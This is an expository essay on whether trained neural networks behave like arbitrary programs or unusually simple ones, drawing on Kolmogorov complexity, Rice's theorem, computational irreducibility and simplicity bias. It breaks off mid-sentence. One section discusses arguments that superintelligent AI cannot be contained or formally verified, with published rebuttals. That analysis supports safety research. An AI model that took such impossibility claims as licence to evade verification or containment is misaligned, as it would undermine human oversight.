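# Are Trained Neural Networks Typical Programs or Unusually Simple Ones?

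## What "typical" and "simple" mean for a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other fixed operations. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. Engineers choose the network's layout, but the weights start out random and training adjusts them. In gradient descent, the training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its error (the loss), works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small batch of examples at each step and takes many steps.

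Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the network is a program in a fairly literal sense. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) treats it as a circuit that performs the same operations on every input, with the weights as a stored table of advice. The largest current models have about a trillion weights. The program was found by a search rather than written by a person. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning works because this search looks for simple, compositional algorithms that explain the data.

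That proposal matters for predicting what a network will do. If the program that the search finds resembles an arbitrary program of its size, running it may be the only way to learn its behaviour. If it is unusually simple, it may be possible to predict its behaviour with less computation, and perhaps to prove things about it. The standard way to define "arbitrary" and "simple" precisely comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object.

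### Kolmogorov complexity and the counting argument

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then halts. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first ten thousand digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program computes them. Ten thousand coin flips almost always have high complexity because the shortest program that outputs them does little more than list them.

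The choice of programming language changes $K$, but only by a constant, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can dominate the complexity of a particular short string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, warn that stating such a string's complexity by itself means little.

A more serious limitation is that no program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and print it. That short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. We can still bound $K$ from above with a file compressor, because the compressed version of a string is a description of it.

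A short description is enough to show that a network is simple, but there is usually no way to prove that one is complex. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, each system of axioms has a threshold, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds it. Failure to compress a network is therefore weak evidence that it is incompressible.

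It is nevertheless easy to prove that nearly all strings are incompressible, by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. The programs shorter than $n-c$ bits number at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-c-1} = 2^{\,n-c} - 1,$$

and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one $n$-bit string in $2^c$ has a description more than $c$ bits shorter than itself. With $n = 20$ and $c = 10$, there are 1,048,576 strings and only 1,023 programs short enough. A saving of more than 20 bits is available to fewer than one string in a million, however long the strings are. The argument applies to every unambiguous way of describing strings, so a cleverer compressor does not escape it. It can only change which strings belong to the lucky few.

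### Typical of which collection

Counting also gives an exact meaning to "typical". Take a finite set $S$ and list its members. Anyone who knows $S$ can pick out a member $x$ by giving its position in the list, which takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits. Grünwald and Vitányi call $x$ typical of $S$ if no description does much better than that:

$$K(x \mid S) \ge \log_2 |S| - \beta,$$

where $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it has $S$ as an input, and $\beta$ is a small constant fixed in advance. Fewer than one member in $2^\beta$ misses the mark by more than $\beta$ bits, a fact that *On Algorithmic Statistics for space-bounded algorithms* (2017) states for any set whatever. In plain terms, a typical member has no simple property that singles it out from nearly all the others.

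Whether something is typical depends on the set $S$ it is compared with. For example, a long string with 0 in every odd position and coin flips in the even ones is typical of strings with 0 in the odd positions, but highly atypical of all strings of its length, since half as many bits are enough to describe it. Every string is also typical of the set that contains only itself. We therefore can't say whether trained networks are typical without specifying $S$, and two people who choose different sets can give opposite answers about the same network and both be right.

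A Boolean function of seven inputs takes seven values, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one output, and checked that it can express almost all of these functions. The network has 2,001 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds. At 32 bits each, the weights form a string of 64,032 bits.

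A trained network can be compared with *all functions on the inputs*. By the counting argument, nearly all of the $2^{128}$ functions are patternless lists of answers. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the other 64. Some $2^{64}$ functions, about $2 \times 10^{19}$, fit the training rows perfectly, one for each possible set of answers on the test rows. A learner that draws evenly from these functions does no better than chance on the test rows, and would get 60 or more of the 64 right about four times in a hundred trillion. A network that generalizes this well is therefore a rare function among those that fit. Sterkenburg (2026) restates the general lesson in *Solomonoff Induction* that every learning algorithm carries restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some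 circumstances and fail in others. It remains an open question why trained networks favor these rare functions.

Simplicity might come from the layout of the network before any training, which is a question about *all weight settings*. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes each weight setting to the function it computes. In the seven-input example, the map sends $2^{64{,}032}$ settings to at most $2^{128}$ functions. That is an average of at least $2^{63{,}904}$ settings per function, but the shares need not be equal. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue for an upper bound on a function's share that falls exponentially as the function's complexity rises. If the shares are that uneven, a network can have typical weights and still compute a very unusual function. Weights are real numbers, so "nearly all settings" has no meaning until someone specifies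 how the weights are drawn, for example from a bell curve of a given width.

Gradient descent might add its own bias. Testing this requires comparing trained networks with *all weight settings that fit the training data*. If random draws from this set behave much like trained networks, gradient descent is just a fast way to find a typical member. If they behave differently, training selects for something beyond fitting the data. A trained network could well be typical of this set even if the function it computes is atypical among functions.

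The last collection, *all programs of the same length*, gives rise to the fear that a network is just arbitrary code, and it is the hardest to apply. Arbitrary programs can loop, branch and run forever, while the seven-input network performs the same fixed number of operations on every row, so the two differ even before training. It is also unclear whether "length" means the 64,032 bits that the weights occupy or the length of the shortest program that does the same job, which for this network cannot be much more than 128 bits.

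### The function, the weights and the computation

The gap between 128 bits and 64,032 shows that "simple" is ambiguous too. A network involves a function (which output goes with which input), a string of weights, and a step-by-step computation from input to output. Any one of these can be simple while another is not.

The function can be at most slightly more complex than the weights, because we can use the weights to run the network on every row and write down the answers. But the weights can be much more complex than the function. Suppose we set the constant in the seven-input network's output unit to a large negative number and draw the other 2,000 weights at random from a modest range. The network then outputs 0 on every row. That function could hardly be simpler, but the weights are almost certainly incompressible apart from the limit on their range.

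Trained weights, by contrast, are not independent random draws. The training code, data and random seed together determine them (if the arithmetic is reproducible), so their complexity cannot exceed the combined length of all three by more than a constant. This limit can be very low. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned only from the rules of its games and play against itself. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of estimating what AI systems will do, points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. AlphaZero is therefore extremely atypical among weight settings of its size. The same limit is useless for large language models. By Fortnow's figures, such a model has about a trillion weights and trains on hundreds of trillions of tokens, at three or four bytes each, so the training text is more than a hundred times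 longer than the weights, even at 32 bits per weight.

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so a fact about a function need not be a fact about the program that computes it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Because the inputs are the points of a grid, the activity of every internal unit can also be displayed as a picture, and a person can see how the network builds up its result. One network, which came out of an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. The researchers rewrote it in ordinary layered form without changing what it computes, then used SGD to train a network to produce the same skull. The outputs match, but the internal pictures look radically different. The evolved network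 comes close to having one component for each regularity in the picture, while the SGD-trained network splits the same regularities across disconnected pieces that interfere with one another. Kumar and colleagues liken the SGD-trained network to spaghetti code, full of copied logic and special cases. These are tiny networks in a toy domain, and the extension to large models is a hypothesis.

Zach Furman points out that a function is simple if some short program computes it, but gradient descent works only on the network's current implementation and its immediate neighbourhood in weight space, so it has no access to that program. Furman also notes that dead units, redundant paths and similar slack can make the effective program much simpler than the number of weights suggests. We can't infer from either point how often training arrives at the short program.

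### Structure and noise

Kolmogorov complexity is an awkward measure for anyone who wants to understand a network, because it is highest for random noise. A million-bit record of coin flips has higher complexity than a million-bit record of the planets' nightly positions measured with an imperfect telescope, even though there is nothing to understand in the coin flips.

Sophistication separates the two. The idea is to describe a string in two parts, by first specifying a set $S$ that contains it and then giving its position within $S$. The first part carries the structure and the second carries the random detail. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, give the definition as

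$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min_S \{\, K(S) : K(S) + \log_2 |S| \le K(x) + c \,\}.$$

Sophistication is the length of the shortest structural part among all two-part descriptions that come within $c$ bits of the best possible length. For the coin flips, $S$ can be the set of all million-bit strings, which takes very few bits to specify, so the sophistication is close to zero. For the planets, $S$ has to be something like the set of records compatible with the law of gravity, certain orbits and a certain size of measurement error. This set has far fewer members and takes more bits to specify. The planetary record has lower complexity than the coin flips but higher sophistication, while a string of a million 0s is low in both.

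The distinction also applies to weights, and complexity alone doesn't capture it. Two trained networks could be equally hard to compress, yet most of the incompressible bits in one might be left over from its random starting point and have no effect on anything that matters, while those in the other might encode a million separate facts.

Sophistication is uncomputable, like $K$, and even harder to estimate. Aaronson and colleagues note that approximating it requires two interdependent searches, one over sets and one over ways to find $x$ within a set. They also show that the output of any short randomized program almost certainly has low sophistication. AlphaZero's weights are such an output, so by this measure they contain hardly any structure. Finzi and colleagues consider this plainly wrong for a system that plays at superhuman level. It happens because the definition doesn't limit running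 time, so the "structure" of AlphaZero can be a few pages of code that repeat the entire training run. Finzi and colleagues propose a time-limited relative of sophistication called epiplexity, which is the length of the model part in the best two-part description when the model has to run within a fixed budget of computation. I think the measure needs some limit of this kind to reflect what an observer could actually learn.

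### Prediction and proof

Two practical questions motivate the interest in simplicity. The first is whether predictive shortcuts exist, meaning methods that estimate a network's behaviour with less computation than running it on enough inputs to reach the same accuracy. The second is whether we can verify the network, meaning prove that it has a given property on every input in a specified set.

For seven binary inputs both are trivial, because 128 runs cover every case. With a hundred binary inputs there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many to run. Sampling helps with common behaviour but not with rare behaviour, because a failure that occurs on one input in a billion takes about a billion runs to find. ARC wants to estimate the frequency of such failures from the weights, even when no sample has contained one.

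A short description does not guarantee either of these. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short, fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. Finzi and colleagues give the standard definition, which is that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers widely assume that one-way functions exist.

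Some questions about a generator are hard to answer even with its full code in view. This matters for networks because their owners have all the weights, whereas a generator's output is unpredictable only while its seed is secret. Suppose a generator turns 256-bit seeds into million-bit strings, and we want to know whether any seed produces a particular string $y$. The answer is yes if $y$ came from the generator, and almost certainly no if $y$ came from coin flips, because the generator has at most $2^{256}$ outputs among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings. An efficient method that could answer correctly from the code would therefore tell the two kinds of string apart, which the definition rules out. So "this program never outputs $y$" can be true of a very short program even though no efficient verifier can establish it.

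A short description also doesn't make a program's behavior easy to predict. Aaronson and colleagues cite Conway's Game of Life, in which a few fixed rules update a grid of cells, as proof that short, fast programs can behave in extremely complicated ways. Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding the outcome is much faster than running them. AlphaZero has a short description, but someone who wanted to use it to predict the next move would have to repeat the training and then still run the network.

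Something that takes a long description can still be predictable. A sequence of a million coin flips has no short description, but we can predict that about half will be heads, give or take a couple of thousand. This works because the sequence is typical of a collection in which nearly every sequence has that property. A network with typical weights could be predictable for the same reason, if someone has worked out what nearly all networks in its collection do.

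## Arguments that trained networks behave like arbitrary programs

Some researchers think the only way to learn what a trained network does is to run it. One argument for this starts from a theorem about all programs, another from experiments with very simple programs, and a third from the pressure on a trained system to compute efficiently.

### Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result by proving that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, calls a property semantic if it depends only on which output goes with which input, and trivial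 if every program has it or none does. "Never outputs a password" is therefore a non-trivial semantic property. The theorem doesn't apply to "has fewer than a hundred lines", because that property concerns the program's text and can be checked by counting.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI, and the paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021. Suppose we had a checker that could always tell whether running a program on an input would harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The argument about superintelligence then goes as follows:

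1. No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program harms people.
2. A superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and its input is as complex as the state of the world.
3. Therefore no procedure can decide whether a superintelligent machine will harm people, and strict containment is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, which engineers use to prove things about software, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They say a machine meant to tackle epidemics or climate change can't be restricted in this way.

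The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objected to both premises in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, while engineers want to know about one program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A person with pencil and paper can simulate any program, just as an AI could, but people choose which procedures to carry out and have reasons for their choices. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

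Rice's theorem implies that every proposed checker fails on some program, but it doesn't establish how common such programs are. So even if trained networks were typical of all programs of their length, the theorem would not show that they are unpredictable.

Fox doubts that Rice's theorem covers the properties people care about. A self-driving bus that takes an hour to choose the right manoeuvre isn't safe, so a sensible definition of "safe" probably includes a time limit. A property with a time limit isn't semantic, because adding pointless loops to a program can make it miss the limit without changing the function it computes. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply. The property may still be undecidable, however, and Fox proves that some properties outside the theorem are undecidable.

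Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary AI model, so they propose building AI systems whose architecture guarantees that they halt. Guaranteed halting isn't quite enough to make a system checkable. For example, a program could take a number $n$, run another program $T$ for $n$ steps, and output "harm" if $T$ has stopped by then and "safe" if it hasn't. This program always halts, and quickly. But because $n$ can be any number, deciding whether the program ever outputs "harm" is still the halting problem.

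A deployed network has fixed weights, limited numerical precision and a maximum input size. A chatbot runs its network repeatedly, adding one token (a word or piece of a word) each time. With unlimited time and memory, such a loop could imitate any program, but real systems limit both. So any question about a network's input-output behaviour is decidable, because we could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, too many for any physical computer to try.

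The serious version of the argument is therefore about how much computation it takes to analyze a network. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of determining whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, accepts any input when it is used to accept or reject inputs. The problem is undecidable for the idealized transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, as on a real computer, but in some settings it is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Comparable problems for simpler networks are NP-hard.

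These worst-case results show that some networks are very hard to check, but they leave open whether training produces such networks. A sorting program is easy to verify, even though no method can verify every program.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case, and argues that the obstacle lies in systems that rewrite themselves. The paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for self-modifying programs in general, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, so CSER's reply applies here too. The result covers all programs that might rewrite themselves, but a particular network that goes through a particular round of retraining is still a finite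 network, as decidable and as hard to check as it was before.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, has a different reason to expect trained networks to be unpredictable, based on his decades of work on cellular automata. These are rows of cells that all update by the same rule. In Rule 30, each cell is black or white, and the whole program is one rule for coloring the next row. A cell in that row is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell above and to its left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black.

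From a single black cell, this rule grows a triangle that is partly regular and partly irregular. The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and then looks random. Its first billion cells include 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white, about as even a split as a billion coin flips would give. The pattern can be described very briefly, but the obvious way to find the $n$th cell of the column is to run the rule for $n$ rows, which takes on the order of $n^2$ updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column, one of which is whether finding the $n$th cell always takes at least on the order of $n$ steps.

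Rule 30 is the standard example of computational irreducibility, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. As of October 2026, according to the project site *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's Rule 30*, nobody had even proved that the center column never starts to repeat. If it did repeat, you could find the cell at step $n$ without running the earlier steps, by dividing $n$ by the length of the cycle and looking up the remainder. Parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proves that the diagonals on the right-hand side are periodic, with periods that are powers of two. Each cell on such a diagonal either copies or flips the previous one, depending on the two diagonals further out, so the period can at most double from one diagonal to the next.

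*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) extends the idea to trained systems. It replaces neural networks with "rule arrays", which are grids of cells like the ones above, except that each position can use either of two rules. The choice of rule at each position acts as a weight. The training method is very simple. It repeatedly switches the rule at a random position and keeps the change if the result is no worse.

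Training arrays by mutation works surprisingly well. Wolfram trained arrays to produce patterns that die out after exactly 50 steps. In a similar task with a target of 30 steps, one run took 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Another array could compute a simple step function fairly accurately after 50,000 mutations. Wolfram also tried three-input Boolean functions that arrays of AND and XOR operations can express, and the arrays learned every one. Different runs on the same task reached different solutions, and most looked like a tangle that just happens to give the right answer.

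Wolfram argues that even very simple programs commonly behave in irreducible ways, so a search can find irreducible computations everywhere. He adds that training keeps whatever works, whether or not a person could understand it. He concludes that machine learning succeeds by picking out existing pieces of complex behaviour that happen to fit the goal, and compares this to building a wall from the stones lying around instead of making bricks to fit. On this view, there is no general explanation of how a trained network works, only limited "pockets" in which its behaviour is reducible.

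Wolfram's claim bears much more directly on trained networks than Rice's theorem does, because it is about what a search tends to find. But his evidence that the arrays are irreducible is mostly that their diagrams look complicated. He didn't search systematically for shortcuts.

Looking complicated is also poor evidence of being complex. Wolfram worked out the smallest possible AND/XOR arrays for some Boolean functions and could see no obvious structure in those either. An array he built for the same kind of function by standard engineering methods was easy to follow but considerably larger. We would expect this from the counting argument, because a shortest description has no redundancy and so looks patternless. A tangled network that nobody can read might therefore still be unusually simple, in the sense that it has a short description.

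The search method also affects what kind of solution is found. For the task of surviving a set number of steps, Wolfram also tried making the single best change each time instead of a random one. Starting from a uniform array, this led to a solution that he calls "very 'mechanical' (if slow)". On the step-shaped function, the same method got stuck almost every time. Gradient descent in a real network differs from both methods because it adjusts all the weights slightly at once. In their work with pictures of skulls, Kumar and colleagues found the reverse of what Wolfram's mutations might suggest, with the evolved network tidy and the network trained by SGD tangled. These results don't establish what gradient descent does in a large model, but together they make it risky to infer a solution's character from the fact that some search found it.

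Irreducibility is also hard to apply to a network. For Rule 30, it is a claim about how the computation needed for prediction grows with the number of steps. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so a single run takes little computation and needs no shortcut. Knowing what the network does across an enormous number of inputs is harder. A process can be irreducible in each run and still have predictable averages. Nobody knows a quick way to find the billionth cell of Rule 30's middle column, but the proportion of black cells in the first billion is a good guide to the proportion in the second billion.

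Wolfram's account of what machine learning can't do also leaves more room for prediction than his conclusion suggests. He expects training to fail typically when the task is a specific irreducible computation, and to succeed on many "human-like tasks". A very small transformer he trained could continue a sine wave far beyond its training data, but could not correctly continue a more complicated curve. If training mostly succeeds on tasks with some regularity, a predictor can use that regularity too. The inner workings of the array that learned the step-shaped function are tangled, but the easiest way to predict its output is to evaluate the function. This method fails where the array makes mistakes, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about safety. To predict the mistakes, we would need to know something about the array itself.

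Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes the claim about large networks rather than toy systems. Worden argues that any theory of such a network would be a vast list of facts of the form "the weight from this unit to that unit is 0.95423". On this view, the only way to use the list is to run the network, so when the network passes a test, we learn only about that test. Worden compares the network to a calculator that looks up its answers in a huge multiplication table of unknown origin, where the next answer could be wrong even after 120 correct ones.

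But a short theory can describe a long list. If all the products in the table are correct, the rules of multiplication describe it completely, however long it is. Worden assumes that a network's weights have no such summary, which is the question at issue. Tests can also be informative without a theory. If 5% of the table's entries were wrong, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing 120 randomly chosen tests. Worden's argument about guarantees is stronger, because random tests can't rule out rare failures and reveal little about kinds of input they didn't include.

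### The efficiency argument

The arguments so far treat a trained network as one more complicated program. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion, but they suppose that training makes networks unusually good at avoiding wasted work. They introduce a language model built from many locally interacting units, loosely modelled on neurons. An appendix lists properties that they expect any efficient system of this kind to have. The first, "No Easy Simulation", is that no systematic method can predict or approximate the system's behaviour with less computation than running it.

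The argument's premise is that a system that has learned to compute will probably solve its problem with as little effort as it can. If a physical process solves the problem and an easier calculation approximates that process, the learner will use the calculation. For example, the currents in a network of resistors come from the movements of electrons, but Ohm's law gives them with far less work, so a learner would use something like Ohm's law instead of tracking electrons. Similarly, it would rank web pages with a calculation like Google's PageRank instead of simulating billions of people clicking on links. The learner would also have taken any further shortcut that existed, so none remain after training.

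Kosowski and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not test it experimentally. The idea is attractive, but it depends on training rewarding efficient computation, which ordinary training does only indirectly. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and a standard network with a fixed layout performs the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are, so a useless unit takes as much computation to run as a useful one. A network too small for its task is under some pressure to economize, because a unit wasted on one part of the problem is unavailable for another. This pushes it to do more with a fixed number of units but needn't remove all the slack, and if it did, Furman's dead units and redundant paths would be impossible.

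Even a perfectly efficient program can be predictable. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and good sorting programs come close to that minimum. But finding out which item will come first takes only 999,999 comparisons, and a short proof shows, without running the program, that the output will be in order for every list. So even when there is no much faster way to produce a program's output, there can be shortcuts to answering other questions about its behaviour. Similarly, a language model has to produce the next token for each particular text, while someone assessing its safety may only want to know how often it produces a dangerous one.

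Physicists routinely use this gap between detailed and coarse questions, for example to predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for a similar gap in cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into "supercells", threw away some of the detail, and looked at the result only once every few steps. The coarse version is useful if it follows a rule of its own, so that simplifying the starting row and then running the coarse rule gives the same answer as running the original rule and simplifying at the end. They found examples in all of Wolfram's classes of automata, including the complex ones, and in some cases the coarse rule was predictable even though the original appeared to be irreducible. This doesn't mean that every automaton has a useful coarse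 version, or that the coarse facts will be the ones we care about.

Irreducibility is a matter of degree. Wolfram's prize question is whether the $n$th cell of Rule 30 can be found in fewer than about $n$ steps. Suppose it can't, but someone finds a method that takes $10n$ steps. Rule 30 would still count as irreducible by the standard of the prize question, yet the new method would find the billionth cell with a hundred million times less computation than the direct method, which takes $n^2$ updates. For a network, similarly, the practical question is how accurate a method can be with a given amount of computation, and one that is right most of the time may be useful even if it can't guarantee anything.

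Kosowski and colleagues themselves hope for this coarser kind of predictability. They want to build models whose behaviour approaches a limit as the models grow, as the behaviour of a gas does, so that short tests on a large model could indicate how it will behave over longer periods. That is compatible with "No Easy Simulation" only if the lack of shortcuts applies to individual runs and not to statistics over many of them. Researchers can already calculate some such statistics for networks with random weights without running the networks.

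Only the efficiency argument is specifically about trained networks, and if it holds, they are very unlike arbitrary programs, which can do any amount of unnecessary work. Rice's theorem is about programs in general. Wolfram's argument would apply to real networks if gradient descent, like his random mutations, more or less takes the first solution that works. Experiments can test whether it does, and the natural place to start is with untrained networks.

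## Networks with random weights: theory and sampling experiments

In the seven-input example, half of the functions that fit the training rows output 0 on any given unseen row and half output 1, so a learner that draws evenly from these functions does no better than chance on unseen rows. For the same reason, any learning method gets half of the unseen rows right when averaged over all possible target functions, which is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on truly random functions, it did no better on unseen rows than random guessing, and sometimes worse.

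So a network that generalizes must favor some of the functions that fit the training data over others, and the favored ones must be the kind that real tasks involve. This preference could come from training or from the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. To measure how much the map contributes, researchers set the weights at random many times, without training, and count how often each function appears. Algorithmic information theory roughly predicts what they should find.

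### From random programs to random weights

Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit, on a machine that reads bits until it has a complete program and then runs it. Any particular program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. The shortest program that outputs a string $x$ has $K(x)$ bits, so the chance of getting $x$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. Longer programs that also output $x$ add to this chance, but Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that they add no more than a constant factor:

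$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+c}.$$

$P(x)$ is the algorithmic probability of $x$. Up to a constant factor, a string whose shortest program is 20 bits long is $2^{80}$ times as likely as one whose shortest program is 100 bits long.

A network of fixed size is not a general-purpose computer, so Levin's theorem doesn't apply to it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs and always finishes. For a network, the input to the rule is a weight setting, rounded to some finite precision, and the output is the whole function $f$ that the network computes, such as a list of 128 answers. The derivation goes as follows:

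1. Write a program that goes through every weight setting, works out which function each one computes, and makes a table of how often each function occurs. The table contains $P(f)$, the share of weight settings that compute $f$. The program would take absurdly long to run, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The program itself is short, since it only needs the network's layout and the precision of the weights.
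2. Give each function in the table a code word, with shorter words for more common functions, as Morse code gives E a single dot. A standard method called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding produces words of about $1 - \log_2 P(f)$ bits. A function that takes up 1/1024 of the weight settings gets a word of about 11 bits.
3. The program and the code word together are a complete description of $f$. Hence $K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + c$, where $c$ covers the length of the program.
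4. Rearrange this to get $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$.
5. Nobody can compute $K$, so replace it with an estimate $\tilde K$ from a compression method, and let two constants $a$ and $b$ absorb the differences:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) - b}.$$

This is the simplicity-bias bound. A function produced by a large share of the weight settings has to be simple, because its place in the table is a short description of it. Dingle and colleagues estimate $a$ from the number of possible outputs and the largest value of $\tilde K$, and set $b$ to zero unless a sample of the data gives a better value.

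### What the bound leaves open

The argument works only if the rule is much simpler than its typical outputs, because an arbitrary rule can make any output common. Dingle and colleagues show this with two rules, each built from a 32-by-32 matrix of numbers. In both, more than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. When the matrix had a short description, the common outputs were simple. When they filled in the matrix at random, the inputs were spread just as unevenly across the outputs, but how common an output was had no connection with its simplicity.

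Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks pass this test because the code needed to build a network and run it on every input grows very slowly with the number of inputs $n$, while a typical Boolean function takes $2^n$ bits to write down. This argument is convincing for large $n$. With seven inputs, however, 128 bits are enough to write out any function in full, and any realistic program that builds a network and tabulates its functions is longer than that. The constant $c$ then dominates the bound, which guarantees nothing. Dingle and colleagues call these unknown constants perhaps the least understood limitation of the approach, though they find that the bound often works in small systems. For small networks, the theory suggests what to look for, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

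The derivation has four other conditions. There must be many more inputs than outputs, the number of outputs must be large, the rule must be nonlinear, and its outputs must not be mostly pseudorandom. A compressor would rate the digits of π as highly complex, so a rule that often produced such strings would appear to break the bound. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) acknowledges that nobody fully understands which systems will show simplicity bias.

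Even where it holds, the bound is only an upper limit. Levin's theorem also sets a lower limit, which guarantees that every simple string is fairly likely, but the version for fixed rules does not. A network that gave each of the $2^{128}$ functions an equal share would still satisfy the bound, with simple functions far below their limit. As *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out, the bound doesn't force a map to be biased. It only restricts which functions can be common if some are.

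Some simple outputs are rare. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give an example from biology, in which the rule maps a sequence of 15 RNA letters to the shape the molecule folds into. Two symmetrical shapes have the same estimated complexity, 21.4 bits, but random sequences fold into one about 560 times as often as the other. The rarer shape includes several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. A network will similarly have simple functions that random weights rarely produce.

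Together, these rare simple outputs can account for only a small share of weight settings. We can describe any weight setting by giving its function $f$ and then its position among all the settings that compute $f$. If there are $2^n$ settings in total, this takes about $K(f) + \log_2(2^n P(f))$ bits. By the counting argument, nearly every setting needs about $n$ bits, so for nearly every setting $P(f)$ must be at least about $2^{-K(f)}$, which is the ceiling. Dingle and colleagues conclude that outputs whose share is $\Delta$ or more bits below the ceiling have a combined share of at most about $2^{-\Delta+1}$. For example, those at least ten bits below it account for at most about 0.2% of all inputs, again leaving aside an unknown constant.

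Even if random weights favor simple functions, a network with typical weights need not compute one. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so if each has a share of about $2^{-K}$, their combined share is about the same at every level of complexity. Any particular simple function is then far more likely than any particular complex one, but there are so many complex functions that a random network may well compute one of them. If the bias were slightly weaker, complex functions would make up most of the total. For example, if shares fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, the combined share at level $K$ would grow as $2^{K/2}$, and nearly all random networks would compute functions close to the maximum complexity. Whether random networks usually compute simple functions therefore depends on the exact strength of the bias, which has to be measured.

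### Sampling the seven-input network

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network in which each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero if the sum is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They drew between ten million and ten billion weight settings, from normal distributions or from uniform ranges of various widths, and recorded which of the $2^{128}$ possible functions each setting computed.

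If all functions were equally likely, even the largest sample would almost certainly never contain the same function twice. The chance of a single repeat in ten billion draws would be about one in seven quintillion. In fact many functions came up again and again. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed

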